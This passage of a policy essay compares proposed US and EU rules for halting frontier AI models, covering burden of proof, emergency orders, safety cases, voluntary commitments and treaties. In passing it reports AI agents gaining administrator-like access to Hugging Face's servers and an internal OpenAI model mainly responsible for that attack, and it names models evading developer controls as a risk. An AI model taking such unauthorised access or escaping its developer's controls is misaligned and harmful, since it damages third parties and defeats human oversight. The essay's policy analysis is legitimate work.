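If wrongly blocking the model would be as bad as the catastrophe, the regulator should block it when *p*, the probability of catastrophe, is above 50%. This is roughly the "more likely than not" standard of an ordinary civil case. If the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the regulator should block the model when *p* is above about 0.1%. At a probability that low, no government lawyer could prove that a disaster was likely, even though blocking the model would be the right decision.

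American chemical law shows how hard it can be for a regulator to meet the burden of proof. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years building a case against asbestos, which causes cancer, and banned most uses of it in 1989. Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate. The agency lost even though asbestos had already killed a great many people, and a regulator trying to prevent an unprecedented disaster would have no deaths to cite as evidence.

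Akash Wasil and colleagues argued in *Affirmative Safety* (2024) that developers of high-risk AI should have to make a positive case that their activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator. The case could draw on a model's behaviour in tests, its internal workings and how the developer trained it, as well as the company's security and emergency plans. This would be a safety case, like those that British nuclear operators write.

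Perhaps no developer can yet make a convincing case that the most capable models are safe. If so, licensing would amount to a ban until the evidence improves, a drawback that supporters of licensing should admit. A regulator could soften the ban by issuing narrower licences, such as for research in a sealed environment, which require less proof than a public release.

The government usually bears the burden of justifying an emergency order. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and could take effect without notice if the danger left no time for it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

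Anthropic's draft bill would make halting a model harder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that it would require an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington, D.C., would decide. Evaluators who found such a risk would have up to 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it. In July, agents gained something like administrator access to Hugging Face's servers about a day after running their first commands there.

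Depending on how a judge read the word "risk", the government might only have to prove that a model had a substantial chance of causing a disaster soon, which is easier than proving that it would cause one. But the word "imminent" would still exclude a model that is harmless today and likely to become uncontrollable after another year of development, even though the best time to intervene may be long before the danger is imminent.

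A law could combine the two approaches by requiring the government to justify a short emergency order and the developer to present a safety case before restarting. The government could then act quickly on incomplete evidence without having to prove every 90 days that a model nobody understands is still dangerous.

### Four American proposals

Members of Congress had proposed compulsory testing before the incidents of 2026. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before release. In June 2026 Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, published the 269-page draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. LawAI recounts that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and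 that Trahan was motivated partly by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. A demonstration of a model's abilities therefore helped produce a bill before any large disaster.

The other proposals followed quickly. Politico published Anthropic's draft in October. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed within weeks. Trahan produced a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In September, Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) of hearing for years about AI's "existential threat to humankind".

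| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or external use | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay |
| Approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards | Yes, a licence | No licence and no binding federal safety standards | No |
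| Who can halt a model | Commerce Secretary | Government, including by refusing approval | Government, through the Commerce Department | A judge, on proof of imminent risk |
| Direct limits on the pace of progress | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force | Some overridden, with that wording due for revision |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three congressional bills. Its most important provision for existential risk would let CAISI make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Slower progress gives regulators more time to respond to a warning event, even if they have not identified the particular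 danger. CAISI would still have to choose a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate.

Testing before internal use matters almost as much, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers covered internal use in July, but they can only be used once someone notices an emergency.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the final text imposes strict liability, a company like Hugging Face could recover its losses without proving that the developer was careless. The July FRONTIER Act relied on penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, rising to $10 million for disobeying an emergency order, so ignoring a 90-day order could cost $900 million for a single violation. A company expecting to earn more than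 that might decide to pay, so the bill also made wilful disobedience a crime.

Congressional proposals quickly became less restrictive of state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The July bill still stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk. By December, all three congressional bills left stronger state laws in place. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs calling the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Keeping stronger state laws is sensible when the federal regulator is of a new kind, because California can continue to act if that regulator proves weak.

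Anthropic's draft did the opposite on several of these points. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic told Politico that the draft's proposals were "sensible policies" it had promoted since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised changes after the criticism. Anthropic also conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

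None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Maloy is the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor, and the other two congressional bills have none. Democrats will control Congress from January, but they would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

### What the White House asks for now

The federal government currently relies on voluntary arrangements. Under the executive order of June 2026, developers may give federal agencies up to 30 days to assess a new frontier model before release. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, so a company may find it hard in practice to refuse the voluntary checks, even though refusing is currently legal.

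A second arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, covers the companies' internal controls. President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan based on independent audits and strong internal controls. The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, oversees the commitment. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

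The task force and the companies first set dates for the commitments on 3 December. By 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies also accepted January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They face no penalty for missing a deadline, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding".

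These commitments are still worth having, because if Congress requires independent verification, it will take time to train people to do it. If six companies hire auditors this month, more people will have experience by the time a law takes effect. But an auditor who finds an intolerable risk can only report it, and the company can replace the auditor and keep training the model.

### What the EU AI Office can do

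The European Union has gone further than the United States. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and its enforcement powers over them took effect in August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code.

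The Commission can then require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. To demand safeguards after an evaluation, it needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Such a concern is much easier to establish than the imminent catastrophe in Anthropic's draft. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

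The Act's definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable harm to public safety or to society as a whole, though it does not mention extinction. The EU's code of practice for developers lists loss of control as a risk to assess. So the AI Office's mandate is broad enough to include at least some existential risks. It can also demand information and impose real penalties for disobedience, which makes it a strong regulator by the standards of most governments.

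However, a developer does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, and most of the Office's powers depend on the European market. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. If an American company trained a dangerous model and used it only in its own laboratory in California, the Office could probably do very little. The Office could force a company to withdraw a model from Europe, which would protect Europeans from a faulty medical chatbot. But a model that might kill everyone would still endanger them if it continued to run elsewhere.

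### One body for every existential hazard

A regulator for AI could not stop a company from building a mirror bacterium. In *ARCHES*, Critch and Krueger discuss the broader idea of "existential safety systems", which would protect humanity as a whole instead of the users of one technology. A government could apply this idea by making one body responsible for every activity that might cause human extinction, including ones nobody has invented yet.

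The main advantage is speed, because Congress would not need to pass a new law for each new danger. Companies also could not escape oversight by working in a field without a regulator. Over their careers, the staff would become skilled at examining arguments about tiny probabilities, as few specialists are. They would be more likely to catch mistakes like those in the Brookhaven reviews, whether the argument concerned strangelets, pathogens or AI.

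Critch and Krueger also warn that people could misuse such systems. Power to stop anything that might end the world could easily be extended to any activity, because someone can usually invent a story that connects an unpopular activity to a catastrophe. Governments have often used emergencies to justify secrecy and surveillance. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe on the broader definition, and a sufficiently powerful safety body could help cause one.

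The safest version of such a regulator would therefore have wide responsibilities but narrow powers. It could demand information from anyone, publish an assessment and order a pause of perhaps 60 days. For anything longer, it would have to persuade the relevant sector regulator or the legislature. Before ordering a pause, it would have to describe a specific way in which the activity could kill everyone, as Germany's constitutional court required of the woman who challenged CERN. Opponents of mirror bacteria could meet this test, but it would prevent a minister from using the regulator against a newspaper they disliked.

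The body would also collect detailed descriptions of how to destroy the world, which would be very valuable to anyone who wanted to do so. It would therefore have to keep some of its reasons secret, making public oversight harder. Judges with security clearance could review the secret parts, but this is a weaker safeguard than open argument.

### Objections to a powerful regulator

Large companies may end up controlling their regulator. They employ most of the experts, can pay them far more than the government can, and have the money to draft bills. They may also welcome expensive rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit this. It applies its heaviest duties only to very large developers, and it requires verifiers to prove their independence from the industry and government auditors to report on the verification market every year. Experts from universities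 and government laboratories could also help. There would still be a constant danger of companies controlling the regulator, but they have even more control when no regulator exists.

Officials could also abuse vague terms such as "catastrophic" and "imminent". A president might suspend a model because its developer had criticised the government or supported another party. Time limits, written reasons and court review help, and under the July FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive a copy of every order. But an abusive order might still last 45 days, which could be very costly for the company. This risk is a good reason to limit emergency powers and to have independent people, not political appointees, make the technical findings. It is a weaker reason to oppose routine testing, which gives a president fewer opportunities to punish an enemy.

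A regulator may concentrate on harms that people can see. Parents whose child came to harm after using a chatbot, for example, can testify before Congress. But officials who reduced the yearly chance of extinction from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would have nothing visible to show for it, so politicians would be tempted to move their staff to other work. Lawmakers could protect the work by giving extinction risk its own unit and budget and requiring a yearly report on it, though the temptation would probably return with every new scandal.

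Supporters of rapid progress worry more about lost benefits. Suppose a new model would help doctors save a million lives a year, and a 30-day review delays it. About 82,000 people would die because of the delay. Counting only people now alive, the review is still worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. An 18-month pause would have to reduce it by about 1 in 5,500.

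If the total risk from AI is anywhere near the 5% that researchers estimated in 2023, a competent 30-day review of an important new model should easily pass this test. The same review of a minor update to a model that millions of people already use safely would probably fail. The objection is therefore a good reason to exempt minor updates and make reviewers work quickly, but not to release every model without a review.

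New rules may also start too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the main duties would begin in December 2028. If AI kept improving at about 2.7 times its earlier rate, as Anthropic's figures showed in April 2026, it would advance as much in those 18 months as in about four years at the earlier rate. The July FRONTIER Act had somewhat shorter deadlines, with regulations due in 180 days and companies' safety frameworks due after a year.

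A regulator needs time to hire people and write workable rules. The SAFE AI Act would make emergency halting orders available almost immediately, which partly answers the objection. But an emergency power is much less useful before the regulator has hired evaluators, because the Secretary might have to rely on news reports to learn of a danger. Congress could fix this cheaply by requiring companies to report incidents and internal tests from the first day, since receiving reports takes far fewer people than inspecting companies.

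The last common objection is that strict rules would drive dangerous work abroad. A project that could kill everyone endangers the country wherever it is located, unlike a polluting factory, which stops harming its neighbours when it moves. But if a country halves the risk from the work that stays, and the work that leaves becomes twice as risky, the total risk still falls as long as less than a third of the work leaves.

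Companies would also find it hard to leave a country that regulates them. A frontier AI developer needs enormous data centres, reliable electricity and specialised staff, and it wants to sell to American and European customers. A government can make access to its market depend on how a company behaves elsewhere. Governments have much less leverage over a small biology laboratory, or over a foreign government building AI for its own use. Regulating either would require agreements between countries.

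### Agreements between countries

The lawyers Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties, and on the human right to life. If they are right, a government that leaves its AI companies unregulated may be breaking international law even before anyone gets hurt.

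Environmental law gives the argument some support. In a 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that states must take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A court could extend this reasoning to other dangers that cross borders. But scientists agree more about climate change than they do about AI. The opinion was also advisory, and the court can decide a dispute between countries only if they accept its jurisdiction. The duty may therefore be most useful to campaigners and domestic courts, who could cite it when a government claims that it isn't responsible for what private companies do.

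Voluntary declarations are easier to obtain. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The alerts could be valuable because a fault found by one company may also exist in every other company's models. But the signatories set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

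Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made the more ambitious proposal that countries develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year would be very fast for a treaty. The agreement on lifeboats after the *Titanic* took longer, even though governments had no military reason to resist it, as they may with AI.

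The International Atomic Energy Agency is one possible model for overseeing AI. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. If they find a violation, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, but it cannot shut down a plant itself. Just as these inspectors count and weigh uranium, AI inspectors could count specialised chips and monitor large data centres, which would help to enforce a limit on training. They would find it much harder to determine what an AI system could do, and a country that suspected its rivals of cheating might refuse to let them in.
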